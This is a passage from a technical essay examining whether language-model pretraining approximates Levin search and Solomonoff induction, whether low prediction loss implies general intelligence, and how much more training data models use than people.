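The best argument for linking pretraining to Levin search treats pretraining as one part of a larger system. Achille and Soatto prove that a universal solver needs only a source of candidate programs that gives every program nonzero probability, a machine to run them, and a checker. A language model can be the source. Pretraining makes useful steps more probable and so shortens the search, which is what Solomonoff wanted experience to do. On this view, a pretrained model that makes many attempts at a problem, with a checker to test them, is doing a guided Levin search.

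However, the proof requires the network only to give every program some probability. An untrained network that produced random tokens would do this too, so with the same machine and checker it would also be a universal solver, though a hopelessly slow one. Pretraining therefore makes the combined system faster but is not what makes it universal.

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems resembles Solomonoff's scheme more closely, because rewarding the attempts that pass the check also helps the model with later problems. But the model stops after a limited number of attempts, whereas Levin search continues until it finds a solution. If the model makes 64 attempts at a problem and one attempt in a thousand is right on average, it has about a 6 percent chance of finding a correct answer. If only one in a billion is right, it will almost certainly find none, so training has no success to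 reinforce.

Achille and Soatto call the likeness between their framework and reinforcement learning superficial. Reinforcement learning usually looks for a good way to act in one environment, and it counts actions rather than the computation spent choosing them. This difference matters less for a model trained on thousands of varied problems. They also show that repeated sampling is a poor way to search if a single attempt can go on indefinitely. Limiting the length of each attempt solves that problem but rules out any solution that needs a longer attempt.

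Pretraining on its own is much less like Levin search. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters, improves a single setting of them in small steps. It doesn't list programs, test complete solutions, or go back to try all the alternatives. It can still loosely be called a search through the programs the network could represent, an idea that Achille and Soatto trace to a 2015 paper by Łukasz Kaiser and Ilya Sutskever.

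This is why gradient descent is so much faster than Levin search, which couldn't find even a 200-bit program in any realistic amount of time, let alone one as large as a trained network. But gradient descent has no guarantee like Levin's. If small improvements in the loss don't lead to the parameters that would solve a problem, more training may never find them, even if the network could represent the solution. Critics who concede that pretraining could in principle learn anything are therefore conceding more than the theory of universal search supports.

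## Whether trained language models approximate Solomonoff induction

Next-token pretraining doesn't work much like Levin search, but several researchers have argued that it approximates Solomonoff induction. They may mean any of three things:

- Researchers could train a network on purpose so that its predictions come close to Solomonoff's.
- Ordinary language models already predict this way when they continue a sequence in the prompt.
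- Pretraining itself approximates the universal prior, because lowering the loss amounts to finding shorter programs for the text.

Models trained deliberately to approximate Solomonoff induction do so fairly well in small cases. The evidence on ordinary language models is mixed, and the best-known proof about pretraining has a serious gap. Even a model that imitated Solomonoff induction perfectly could have needed any amount of text to train.

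### Training a network on random programs

Training can reward a network for learning from its context. Suppose half the coins in a bag are fair and half have two heads, and a network is trained to predict the next toss in many short sequences, each from one randomly drawn coin. After two heads in a row, the chance that the coin is two-headed is 4/5, so the chance of another head is 4/5 + 1/5 × 1/2, or 90 percent. Forecasting 90 percent gives the lowest average loss, so training pushes the network towards Bayesian prediction, which starts with the true odds of each type of coin and updates them by Bayes' rule after each toss.

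If random programs replace the coins, and each program of ℓ bits has probability 2^−ℓ, the best predictor is Solomonoff induction. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks on outputs of up to 256 symbols. Most random programs print little of interest, so the team used a sampling method that raised the yield of interesting ones 137-fold, and proved that it still leads to a universal prior. They compared transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with four kinds of recurrent network, which read one symbol at a time. Each network trained on 64 million sequences, or up to 16 billion symbols. Generating the data required only computation, but training a network to learn quickly took a lot of data.

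Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so the team compared the networks with an upper bound on its loss. If the program behind a sequence has a prior probability of 2^−30, Solomonoff induction loses at most 30 bits on the whole sequence. All the networks beat this bound, and larger ones generally did better. This is impressive because the bound is calculated from the program itself, which the networks are never given. But Grau-Moya and colleagues call the bound "rather loose". Other programs may produce the same sequence, and if the prior probabilities of all such programs add up to 2^−10, Solomonoff induction loses only 10 bits. A network that lost 25 bits would then beat the bound but still lose 15 bits more than Solomonoff induction.

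A better check uses sources for which the best possible predictor can be run. When each bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits, that predictor is context tree weighting, the method used in the working approximation of AIXI. After training on such sequences, the largest transformers and LSTMs (a kind of recurrent network) matched it, but only at their training length of 256 symbols. At 1,024 symbols the transformers failed, while the LSTMs did much better. Solomonoff's theorem limits the total excess loss however long the sequence gets, so a predictor that fails beyond its training length lacks the property that makes Solomonoff induction attractive.

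Training on random programs also slightly improved transformers' accuracy on 15 unfamiliar algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* describes generating data by passing random characters through neural networks with random weights, which produces output with some structure but no meaning. A transformer trained only on this output predicted better than chance on all six simple test datasets, and on some of them it beat a method that predicts from the last few characters. The results improved with scale, and models that started this way learned faster and generalised better when they later trained on real data. So some of what helps a model learn from its context is not specific to language. On some artificial sources, the method that uses the last few characters still did better than the transformer, even though the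 sources were designed to have a better solution.

### From random programs to human writing

Commercial language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* that the same reasoning applies to these models. On their account, pretraining is like the coin exercise with a far bigger bag, because the code, mathematics and prose on the internet come from many different processes. They argue that the trained model approximates Bayesian prediction over all these processes, and that the mixture is broad enough to be roughly universal.

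The coin exercise also shows the weakness of this argument. A network learns the odds of the coins in its own bag, so its training doesn't guarantee good forecasts for a coin with different odds, such as one that lands heads 30 percent of the time. Genewein and colleagues accept that the theory offers no guarantee outside the training distribution, and that the gap between current models and Solomonoff induction is still large.

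Some of the best evidence offered that language models learn general methods comes from data compression. A good predictor makes a good compressor, because a code can use fewer bits for data to which the predictor assigns high probability. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained only on text, compressed image data to 48 percent of its original size and audio to 21 percent. The image format PNG reached 62 percent, and the audio format FLAC reached 30 percent. These figures exclude the size of Chinchilla itself, which was many times larger than the data. When the model's size is included, PNG and FLAC compress much better.

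Other evidence counts against the Bayesian account. Genewein and colleagues cite work by Falck and others who found that large language models systematically violate a requirement of Bayesian prediction. When the order of the observations carries no information, a Bayesian's current forecast must equal the average of its possible forecasts after the next observation, weighted by their probabilities. In the coin example, the forecast after two heads is 90 percent. Another head would raise it to 94.4 percent and a tail would cut it to 50 percent, so the weighted average is 0.9 × 94.4 + 0.1 × 50, or about 90. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only from a perfectly trained model. That is fair, but it means the theory doesn't predict how close any real model comes to Bayesian behaviour.

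### Wan and Mei's proof

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim to prove that pretraining approximates the universal prior and that next-token prediction approximates Solomonoff induction. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A trained model can compress a text x without losing anything, and the lower its loss on x, the shorter the result. A program that contains the model's weights, the compressed text and a random seed can therefore print x and then continue it.
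2. The weights are the same for every text, so Wan and Mei build them into the universal computer, where they no longer count towards the program's length.
3. Adding up 2^−length over these programs, one for each seed, gives a computable quantity M̄(x). Many other programs also print x, so M̄(x) can't exceed the universal prior M(x).
4. Lower loss shortens the compressed text, which raises M̄(x) towards M(x).
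5. Dividing M̄ for a text plus one more token by M̄ for the text alone gives, after normalisation, the model's own probability for that token. If M̄ is close to M, the model's prediction is close to Solomonoff's.

The "if" condition in step 5 can fail. Suppose M gives two possible continuations 9 units and 1 unit of weight, and M̄ gives them 1 unit each. M̄ never exceeds M, as step 3 requires, but it predicts 50–50 where Solomonoff induction predicts 90–10. Training doesn't close this gap in general, because a model's probabilities must add up to one. If it gives typical web pages shorter codes, it must give other strings longer ones.

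Much of the argument would also work for a useless model, such as one that gives every token the same probability whatever came before. That model can still encode any text, its M̄ stays below M, and step 5 recovers its uniform predictions. The construction can rewrite almost any predictor as a sum over programs. Only the assumption that M̄ is close to M connects the construction with Solomonoff induction.

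That assumption conflicts with Wan and Mei's own code lengths, which include about 2 bits of overhead per token. After 1,000 tokens, M̄ is smaller than the model's probability for the text by a factor of at least 2^2,000. M can be smaller than the model's probability by at most a fixed factor, because M averages over predictors that include the model. So M̄ and M move further apart as the text gets longer. A better code would remove nearly all of this overhead, but the proof would still need a reason to think that M̄ is close to M.

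Step 2 is legitimate, since the theory allows any universal computer, but it builds the whole trained model into the universal prior from the start. For a model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each, that is about a trillion bits. The proof doesn't count the text used to train the model, so it shows nothing about sample efficiency.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, report that a later version of Wan and Mei's paper states the assumption openly. Zenil and colleagues accept the construction but deny that lowering the loss is enough to make a model a Solomonoff predictor. They are right that the loss rewards matching the training data, whatever it is, and contains no preference for short programs. In the DeepMind experiment, that preference came from how the team generated the data. But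 a network could also pick up a similar preference from ordinary text or from its architecture, as Zenil and colleagues grant. They mention a paper by Young and Witbrock that proposes modelling transformers as bounded approximations to Solomonoff induction, but whether trained models behave that way has to be tested.

### Tests on language models

One such test has text-trained models predict the outputs of random programs. A one-week project in 2025 tried this with GPT-2, a series of OpenAI models from 2019, on 10,000 binary sequences from a generator adapted from DeepMind's. The GPT-2 models easily beat baselines that predict from the last few bits, even though the baselines had trained on similar sequences. They also came close to a transformer trained specifically for the task, although that transformer trained for only about a tenth as many steps as DeepMind's. Larger GPT-2 models were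 not consistently better than smaller ones, though they may have been slightly better on long sequences. Most of the sequences were short, and random programs tend to print simple patterns. The result therefore shows that GPT-2 can pick up such patterns in an unfamiliar format, but not that it approximates Solomonoff induction.

Zenil and colleagues gave 26 newer models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, a stricter test. They listed 177,591 simple programs that print endless sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Some repeat one digit or a short block, and others compute each digit from the previous one or two using a fixed rule. Unlike the set of all programs, this list is small enough for a computer to calculate the exact mixture, which gives shorter programs more weight. "Print 1 forever" gets about a tenth of the total weight, and each of the most complex rules gets less than a millionth.

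The criterion uses the bound behind Solomonoff's theorem, by which a mixture never trails a predictor of weight w by more than log₂(1/w) bits. Zenil and colleagues added to their mixture a simple code, the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, which predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. They gave it a weight of 0.10, which makes the limit log₂(10), or 3.32 bits. They then measured how far each language model trailed the same code on the model's worst sequence. After 24 digits, the shortfalls were:

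| Predictor | Bits behind the code |
|---|---|
| Mixture that includes the code | at most 3.32 |
| Best language model | 4.5 |
| Guessing all three digits equally | at most about 32 |
| Median language model | 36.5 |
| Worst language model | 128 |

The row for guessing comes from the standard formula for the code, not from the paper. Guessing with equal probabilities loses 38 bits over 24 digits, and the code always loses at least 5.6 bits. The median model therefore did worse than guessing on its worst sequence, which is possible only if it was confident in wrong answers.

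Zenil and colleagues also tested whether the predictions fit any weighted mixture of the listed programs. They did not fit in 80 of 91 test runs, and the other 11 were too noisy to tell. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Solomonoff induction over all programs would also fail the test. Every listed program is deterministic, so a predictor fails if it gives any noticeable probability to a sequence that none of them would print.

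Model size made no clear difference. In one family, larger models resembled the program mixture more, and in another they resembled it less. Putting a space after each digit removed most of the trend in the first family and moved one model's score from one extreme to the other. Further training on instructions or reasoning also made little difference. Zenil and colleagues conclude that next-token training alone doesn't produce Solomonoff induction and that none of these models has the reference mixture's guarantee. They don't claim that a neural network could never do so.

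### How a defender could reply

The 3.32-bit limit applies to a mixture in which the researchers chose the code's weight themselves. Solomonoff induction would set that weight by the length of the shortest program for the code, which depends on the choice of universal computer. If that program were 130 bits long, about 16 characters of ordinary text, the limit would be 130 bits, and even the worst model would have stayed within it.

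Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that a model could satisfy the guarantee with a larger constant, so they followed six models for 256 digits. The three that had come closest to the limit levelled off at shortfalls of about 7 to 13 bits, as a mixture would if it gave the code a smaller weight. The shortfalls of the other three kept growing, and at the fastest rate, ten times as many digits would nearly quadruple the shortfall. This is the most damaging result, because a mixture that contains the code can't fall behind it without limit, but 256 digits can't show whether the growth would continue. The contrast between the two groups is also uncertain, because the test counts only the probabilities of the three digits and rescales them to add up to one, and the models that levelled off had put the most probability on other tokens.

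A defender could also object that nobody trained these models to predict the output of tiny programs. A fairer comparison would be with a Solomonoff predictor that had already read the same trillions of tokens. It too would have strong expectations about how digits appear in print, and nobody knows how many bits it would lose before abandoning those expectations. Zenil and colleagues partly address this objection, because they also trained a network on sequences from their list, and it did 112.4 bits worse than the code. But the test included random sequences, which none of the listed programs prints. The reference mixture passes because its designers included the code in it, but a network that had learned the list perfectly would still fail badly, since it would give most random sequences almost no probability.

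Any test with an exact right answer has a similar limitation, because it has to replace the set of all programs with a set that a computer can handle. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) compares language models with an exact mixture of programs limited to 128 memory cells and 1,024 steps, and acknowledges that such programs are universal only as an idealisation. It is also unclear whether Zenil and colleagues' results hold for larger models, since the largest model they tested is about a fiftieth the size of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model.

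Zenil and colleagues favour an explicit search through programs for learning from little data. In a small experiment, they tested how well several methods could predict the next 64 bits of a sequence generated by a hidden rule, given the first 16. A small transformer trained only on those 16 bits got 54 percent right, hardly better than chance. A search through 11,250 candidate rules got 65 percent when it gave shorter rules more weight, and 75 percent when it gave equal weight to every rule that fitted the first 16 bits. The comparison favours the search, because its list of candidates included the right rule and the transformer had no earlier training. Since equal weights did better than Solomonoff's preference for short programs, the search's advantage probably came mostly from its list, which is a strong prior for this particular task.

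## Whether low prediction loss entails general intelligence

A language model doesn't have to resemble Solomonoff induction to become intelligent. The usual argument for next-token training is that text records the results of people's thinking, so a model that predicted it well enough would have to do whatever thinking produced it. This is close to correct for a perfect predictor, but it is much harder to prove anything about the imperfect predictors that developers can train.

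### The limit argument

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, the essay on GPT-3 mentioned earlier, follows a model as it learns to predict English one character at a time. An untrained model needs 8 bits per character. Once it has learned how often letters and spaces occur, it needs about 5 bits, and learning to spell brings that down to 3 or 4. It then learns which words go together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington", and the loss falls below 3. At around 2 bits, its sentences start to make sense.

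By then the model has learned the easy regularities, and its remaining errors are ones like calling a woman "he" halfway through a sentence or having ice cream melt in a freezer. The essay estimates that people playing the same guessing game get down to about 0.7 bits, more than 0.4 bits better than the models of the time. It argues that a model would need logic, common sense and a grasp of what people are thinking to close that gap. If a model could predict every text as well as a person can, including maths lessons and conversations, it could do any job that consists of writing.

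In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave a shorter version of this argument on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *Ilya Sutskever*. He said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it, including the thoughts, feelings and ideas behind people's words. He thought prediction might even take a model past human ability, because a model asked what a person of exceptional insight would do might extrapolate from its data on ordinary people. He expected this to work only up to a point, and thought artificial general intelligence would probably not take exactly this form.

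Predicting some text requires more than human ability. A hash function turns an input, such as a password, into a code that nobody can feasibly reverse. A person can easily write a web page that lists codes, each followed by its password, by choosing the passwords first. But anyone predicting the page from left to right would have to recover each password from its code. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, concludes that GPT models are trained on a harder task than being a human. The loss can therefore reward abilities that people lack, even when the training data is human writing.

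The hash example also shows how little we can infer about real models from the limit. Suppose the password is 128 random bits and only one password matches the hash. A predictor with unlimited computing time could try every password, so it would have no loss on the right one. For any computer that people could build, the password might as well be random, and the loss would be 128 bits. Nobody could therefore build a perfect predictor of the internet. If one existed, it would have to be generally intelligent, but it would also have to do many impossible things. The argument doesn't show how much of that intelligence a model would gain before it could improve further only by doing the impossible things.

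A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argues that brains also work partly by reducing errors in predicting sensory input. Reducing those errors without limit would be about as hard as doing the same for the internet, yet people are far from omniscient. Knowing that an objective has no upper limit therefore doesn't tell us how far a learner with limited resources will get.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* calls the argument that low prediction loss entails general intelligence "logically impeccable" but says that it never seemed convincing, since AIXI also solves intelligence in theory. Learning to reason from text might have taken more text than exists, or a model might have kept learning facts without learning to reason. GPT-3's performance made the argument convincing, but that is empirical evidence rather than a logical reason to accept it.

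### Likely answers and true ones

A separate objection, from the 2025 essay that dismissed the prompt "The solution to alignment is:", is that pretraining teaches a model which continuations are likely on the internet, and likely continuations needn't be true. Today, speculation or a remark that nobody has a solution would follow those words. A perfect predictor would continue in the same way, even if it could somehow work out the answer. Pretending that the prompt comes from a textbook printed in 2050 doesn't help much, because a perfect predictor would know that such text now comes from fiction or from people experimenting with prompts.

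Text may also contain too little information to determine the thinking behind it. Many thought processes can produce the same words, so even an ideal Bayesian reasoner would have to spread its belief across them. Scientists run experiments partly because observation alone often can't determine which of several explanations is right.

This objection weakens Sutskever's argument about an imaginary genius more than it weakens premise 1, which requires only broad competence. The internet has plenty of text by competent people, and a model that predicted such text well would usually be predicting correct work. The model might also have abilities that rarely appear in its most likely continuations, and post-training could bring them out by rewarding correct answers instead of likely ones. Paul Christiano, replying to Yudkowsky, expects a predictor to become much smarter than people in the limit,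 but adds that the loss function alone doesn't determine how a model does its most useful thinking.

### Rare inferences and the average

Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a hard inference. A better model would be nearly certain of the right token, but a model that can't make the inference gives it a probability of under 1 percent. The weaker model's loss on that token is then 5 nats higher, which raises its mean loss by 5/10,000, or 0.0005 nats per token. It could make up the difference by raising the probability of every correct token by a factor of 1.0005, for example from 50 percent to 50.025 percent. The mean loss alone therefore can't distinguish a model that reasons from one that predicts common phrases slightly better.

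*The Scaling Hypothesis* gives a similar example, a 73-character sentence about a woman called Janelle. A model that always chooses "she" over "he" has a loss one bit lower over the whole sentence than a model that guesses, a difference of less than 0.02 bits per character. Mistakes that depend on text further back, such as forgetting that somebody has died, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character to the loss.

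These tokens can still matter in training, even though they add little to the average loss. DeepSeek's smaller V4 model trained on 32 trillion tokens. If one in 10,000 needed a hard inference, missing all 3.2 billion of them at 5 nats each would add 16 billion nats, or about 23 billion bits, to the total loss. A learner that looked for the shortest description of its data, as Solomonoff induction in effect does, would accept a program of up to 23 billion bits (nearly 3 gigabytes) that got them right.

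The calculation gives a smaller benefit per rule if the hard tokens require many different inferences. With ten million kinds of inference, each would come up 320 times, and learning it would save about 2,300 bits, or 290 bytes, in total. An ideal learner would then adopt a rule only if it was very short or shared most of its parts with other rules. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find even those rules. Averaging is therefore a strong objection to inferring intelligence from the loss, but a weaker objection to the claim that lowering the loss rewards intelligence.

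*The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that the last reductions in loss require the most intelligence, so small improvements late in training are worth the most. That is probably true of some of them, but a model can also reduce the last part of its excess loss by memorising more isolated facts.

### Text unlike the training data

The loss is also an average over one collection of text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, guessing blindly, by assigning every token equal probability, adds at most 11.5 nats to the loss on a token. A model with an average excess loss of 0.01 nats could guess blindly on about one token in a thousand if it predicted the rest as well as possible. If those tokens all belonged to one kind of problem, the model would be useless at that problem despite its low average loss. A low loss also doesn't restrict how a model handles text that never occurs in the data.

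General intelligence includes the ability to do tasks unlike those in training, so no one can prove that low loss implies general intelligence without a further assumption about how networks generalise. Networks often do generalise well, but this depends on the network and its training data, and researchers have to establish it by experiment.

Accurate predictions aren't enough to prove that a model has learned the laws behind what it predicts. Ptolemy predicted the positions of the planets fairly well by combining circular motions, with no notion of gravity, but his method would have been no help with a spacecraft that fires its engine. Similarly, Vafa and colleagues reported in 2025 that a neural network predicted orbits well without having learned Newtonian mechanics. Their result doesn't show that language models lack such knowledge, because training only on orbits does little to make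 a model learn about forces, whereas language models are also trained on physics textbooks.

### Predicting a choice and making one

A model with low loss can also be wrong about the results of its own actions. Suppose it is trained on thousands of stories in which an expert knows which of two boxes holds a prize and always opens that one. The model learns that when somebody opens the left box, the prize is inside, which is true in every story. The model then has to choose a box itself, with no information about where the prize is. It picks the left box at random, treats the choice as if an expert had made it, and predicts with certainty that the prize is there, although the real probability is one half.

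Statisticians write the two quantities as

P(prize on the left | someone opened left) = 1

P(prize on the left | do(open left)) = 1/2

The "do" marks an action that the agent chose for itself. The expert's choice carries information about the prize because the expert's knowledge caused it, but the model's random choice carries none. Ortega and others call the false beliefs that result when a model treats its own choice as evidence "delusions".

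Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, works out what an ideal predictor would have to do to avoid them. His agent uses a Solomonoff-style mixture of programs, each of which generates whole histories of actions and observations. After each step it updates the weight of every program p by this rule:

new weight of p ∝ old weight of p × (probability that p gave to the latest observation, given the actions so far)

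An ordinary predictor would also multiply by the probability that p gave to the agent's action. Ortega leaves that factor out, so after choosing the left box, the agent stays at 50–50 until it looks inside.

He then proves that such an agent can learn to act by prediction alone, under one demanding condition. Whenever an action is due, something like a coin toss decides whether the world or the agent supplies it, and the agent can't tell beforehand which it will be. The actions that the world supplies serve as demonstrations. The agent's total divergence from what the world would have done in its place then has a ceiling:

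total expected divergence ≤ r × ln(1/w)

Here w is the starting weight of the program that describes the world, and r is the highest odds that the agent, rather than the world, gets the turn. If the agent gets at most three turns in four, r is 3. With a world program 1,000 bits long, ln(1/w) is about 693 nats, so the agent can diverge by no more than about 2,100 nats over its lifetime. The bound on prediction error follows from the same step used to prove Solomonoff's theorem, and the coin toss extends it from the actions the agent watches to those it takes.

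Language models don't meet the condition. During pretraining, every token comes from the training data, while in use the model writes all of its own turns, usually after a marker that shows whose turn it is. Ortega explains that this matters because hypotheses can fit everything the agent has observed equally well and still imply different actions. Even where his guarantee holds, it ensures only that the model imitates what the source of its training data would have written.

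A language model can still learn about cause and effect. Its training data includes reports of experiments, many of them randomized, and reinforcement learning later exposes it to the results of its own attempts. But a model could predict people's decisions almost perfectly and be badly wrong about the results of its own decisions.

### The Direct Approach

The most explicit attempt to get from loss to ability asks how long a model can write before a judge could tell it from a person. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, call the resulting forecasting method the Direct Approach. It works as follows:

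1. An ideal judge reads a text token by token and starts with even odds that a person or the model wrote it. The judge knows exactly what probability each of them would give to every token.
2. Each token multiplies the odds by the ratio of those two probabilities. If the person was twice as likely to write it, the odds in favour of the person double.
3. When a person did write the text, the logarithm of the odds rises by the model's excess loss per token, on average.
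4. To reach odds of 99 to 1, the logarithm has to rise by ln 99, or about 4.6. The judge therefore needs about 4.6 divided by the excess loss.

An excess loss of 0.01 nats per token gives 4.6/0.01, or about 460 tokens. A human judge would miss many clues, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply this number by a slowdown factor. They put the factor between about 10 and 290, based on estimates from staff at Epoch, the research organisation behind the paper. The last column below uses a factor of 50.

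| Excess loss, nats per token | Tokens for an ideal judge | Tokens for a judge 50 times slower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 18 | 920 |
| 0.01 | 460 | 23,000 |
| 0.001 | 4,600 | 230,000 |
| 0.0005 | 9,200 | 460,000 |

The bottom row shows the model that misses one hard inference in every 10,000 tokens. A single miss adds 5 nats of loss and moves the odds to about 148 to 1, so the ideal judge needs to see only one. The Direct Approach therefore addresses the problem of averaging, because a rare failure can go undetected in a short text, but not in one long enough to contain several chances to fail. Anyone who wants a model to do a particular job has to require that its output pass for human over the length of that job.

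Barnett and Besiroglu then use a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from model size and amount of data, to work out how much computation would bring the excess loss low enough. They present the answer as an upper bound because passing for an expert should be enough to do the expert's work but isn't necessary. A program can play Go superbly, for example, without passing for a human player. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, the forum post that introduced the method, also says that the method doesn't describe how developers will train transformative AI.

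The bound is probably very loose. Under the scaling law Barnett and Besiroglu use, DeepMind's Chinchilla had an excess loss of about 0.25 nats, so an ideal judge would need only about 18 tokens to be confident that a person rather than Chinchilla wrote a text. Reducing the excess loss to 0.01 nats would take roughly a billion times Chinchilla's training computation. Yet models became useful for writing and programming while their excess loss was still far above that level.

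*Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) describes the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound. The forecast depends on the scaling law holding over many more orders of magnitude than anyone had tested. It also requires a very precise estimate of the unavoidable loss, because excess loss can't be measured directly. If that estimate is off by 0.01 nats, an apparent excess of 0.01 could be 0.02, which would halve the 460 tokens, or it could be zero. The required length is largely a guess, with Epoch's estimates ranging from about 3,100 tokens at the 15th percentile to 142,000 at the 85th.

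A small excess loss also doesn't guarantee that a model writes like a person, because training measures loss on human text, while users read the model's own text. Suppose that at every token a model gives 1 percent of its probability to nonsense that no person would write, and is otherwise perfect. Its excess loss is only 0.01 nats, but it writes nonsense about once in 100 tokens, so the ideal judge would catch it well before the 460th token. Another comment on Yudkowsky's post attributes a version of this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who also worries that one mistake leads to the next. In the comment's example, a model analysing a chess game wrongly writes that the queen was captured, and then reasons from the wrong position.

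Other commenters replied that a model can notice a mistake and correct it, as people do. We can't tell from the excess loss whether it does. In the simple case where a model never recovers, one that produces nonsense a tenth as often can write about ten times as far before it fails, so lower loss helps but doesn't remove the problem.

The assumption that passing for human implies competence is hardest to defend for scientific work. The ideal judge knows how probable each text is, but not whether its claims are true. A model could match the whole distribution of scientific papers by inventing plausible results in realistic proportions, without discovering anything, and a judge who had only the text could not tell. The assumption is safer for work that can be checked from the text itself, such as a proof or a program that has to run.

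### Loss and test scores

When *The Scaling Hypothesis* appeared, nobody could say what a given reduction in loss would buy. The essay put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73, called this a halving, and asked what another 30 percent would add. Its answer was "I don't know." (The first figure is in bits and the second appears to be in nats. In bits GPT-3's loss would be about 2.5, so the drop was closer to a quarter.)

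Researchers have since found that loss and test scores usually move together. Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 that models that compress text better tend to have higher average benchmark scores. Mayilvahanan and others reported a stronger relationship in 2025, finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on this result without testing it, and they also cite a finding that as few as 39 percent of tasks scale reliably.

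The requirement that the data stay the same greatly limits what loss can show. A model trained on nursery rhymes could reach a very low loss on nursery rhymes and know nothing else, so a loss of 2 bits doesn't correspond to any fixed level of ability. Loss can rank models that learned from the same text, which helps developers choose between designs, but it can't show that the text was sufficient for general intelligence.

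*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compares models of several sizes and several strategies for expanding the training data. Across all the runs, average accuracy on five language tests depended only on the loss. On harder tests of mathematics, trivia and programming, smaller models score close to chance, so the paper instead compares the probability each model gave to the reference answers. That measure is itself a prediction loss, which makes its agreement with the overall loss less surprising.

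Small differences in loss are less informative. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), every model trained on altered copies of its text beat the baseline's average accuracy of 41.0 percent. But the ranking by loss only weakly matched the ranking by accuracy, and a model that scored 43.3 percent came third on loss. These models had 150 million parameters, and a 0.05 difference in loss corresponded to a difference of only one or two percentage points in accuracy, so much of the mismatch may be noise.

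Noise is a less convincing explanation for results after further training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) describes five groups of small models. Within each group, developers varied weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training, and then trained the models on reasoning tasks with worked steps. Lower pretraining loss tended to go with better results, but in three groups some models with lower loss did worse. The weight decay that gave the lowest pretraining loss wasn't always the best for reasoning.

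Liu and colleagues reported in 2022 that models with the same pretraining loss could perform differently on later tasks. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) notes that researchers have looked for better predictors of this performance, including the curvature of the loss, or how sharply it rises when the parameters change slightly.

Two models with the same prediction loss can differ in how many problems they solve. Suppose there are ten problems, each with one correct solution. Model A gives every solution a probability of 1/2, so its loss is 1 bit per problem and 10 bits in total. Model B gives nine solutions a probability of 1 and the tenth a probability of 1/1,024, so its total loss is also 10 bits. With one attempt at each problem, A solves five on average and B solves about nine. With 64 attempts at each, A will almost certainly solve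 all ten, while B has only a 6 percent chance of solving the last. B therefore does better on an ordinary test, but A is more likely to produce a correct solution to every problem for reinforcement learning to reward. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) treats the probability that a pretrained model gives to good answers as what matters for post-training, and warns that average loss can be a poor guide to it.

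Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predict benchmark accuracy directly from the training budget, without using loss. When the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed, a simple power law describes the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests, and they report that this extrapolates better than predictions based on loss. This helps in planning larger models, but a smooth curve on familiar tests is weak evidence of how a model will perform on tasks unlike those in training.

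Post-training may account for the largest gap between loss and ability. SemiAnalysis credits it with 18 months of gains at OpenAI. If that is right, those gains came with no change in the pretraining loss.

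## How much more data models use than people

Premise 3 holds that language models need far more data than another possible learner would need to become as competent. People are the obvious comparison, because they become generally intelligent after hearing and reading a tiny fraction as many words as a model trains on. The words are fairly easy to count, but the count is harder to interpret, because a person also has senses, a body and a brain shaped by evolution.

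### Counting the words

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assumes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. With 15 waking hours a day, that makes just under 200 million words by age 18. Patel calls these words tokens, but a word averages about one and a third tokens, so 260 million tokens would be closer. He estimates that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which he describes as close to a million times as much.

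The ratio depends on which person and which model go into it:

| Person | Model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, 200 million tokens | 20 trillion tokens | 100,000 |
| Adult, 200 million tokens | 33 trillion (larger DeepSeek-V4) | 165,000 |
| Adult, 200 million tokens | 200 trillion | 1,000,000 |
| 13-year-old, 100 million words | 33 trillion | about 250,000 |
| Five-year-old, 50 million words | 33 trillion | about 500,000 |
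| 13-year-old, 100 million words | 1.4 trillion (Chinchilla) | about 10,000 |

By Patel's figure for an adult, a model would have to train on 200 trillion tokens to use a million times as much data as a person. Developers of open models have disclosed much smaller totals, including 33 trillion for DeepSeek, 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't usually publish their totals, so the million-fold figure relies on a guess about them. Reinforcement learning could raise the totals, since a model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, but they would then include text the model wrote itself.

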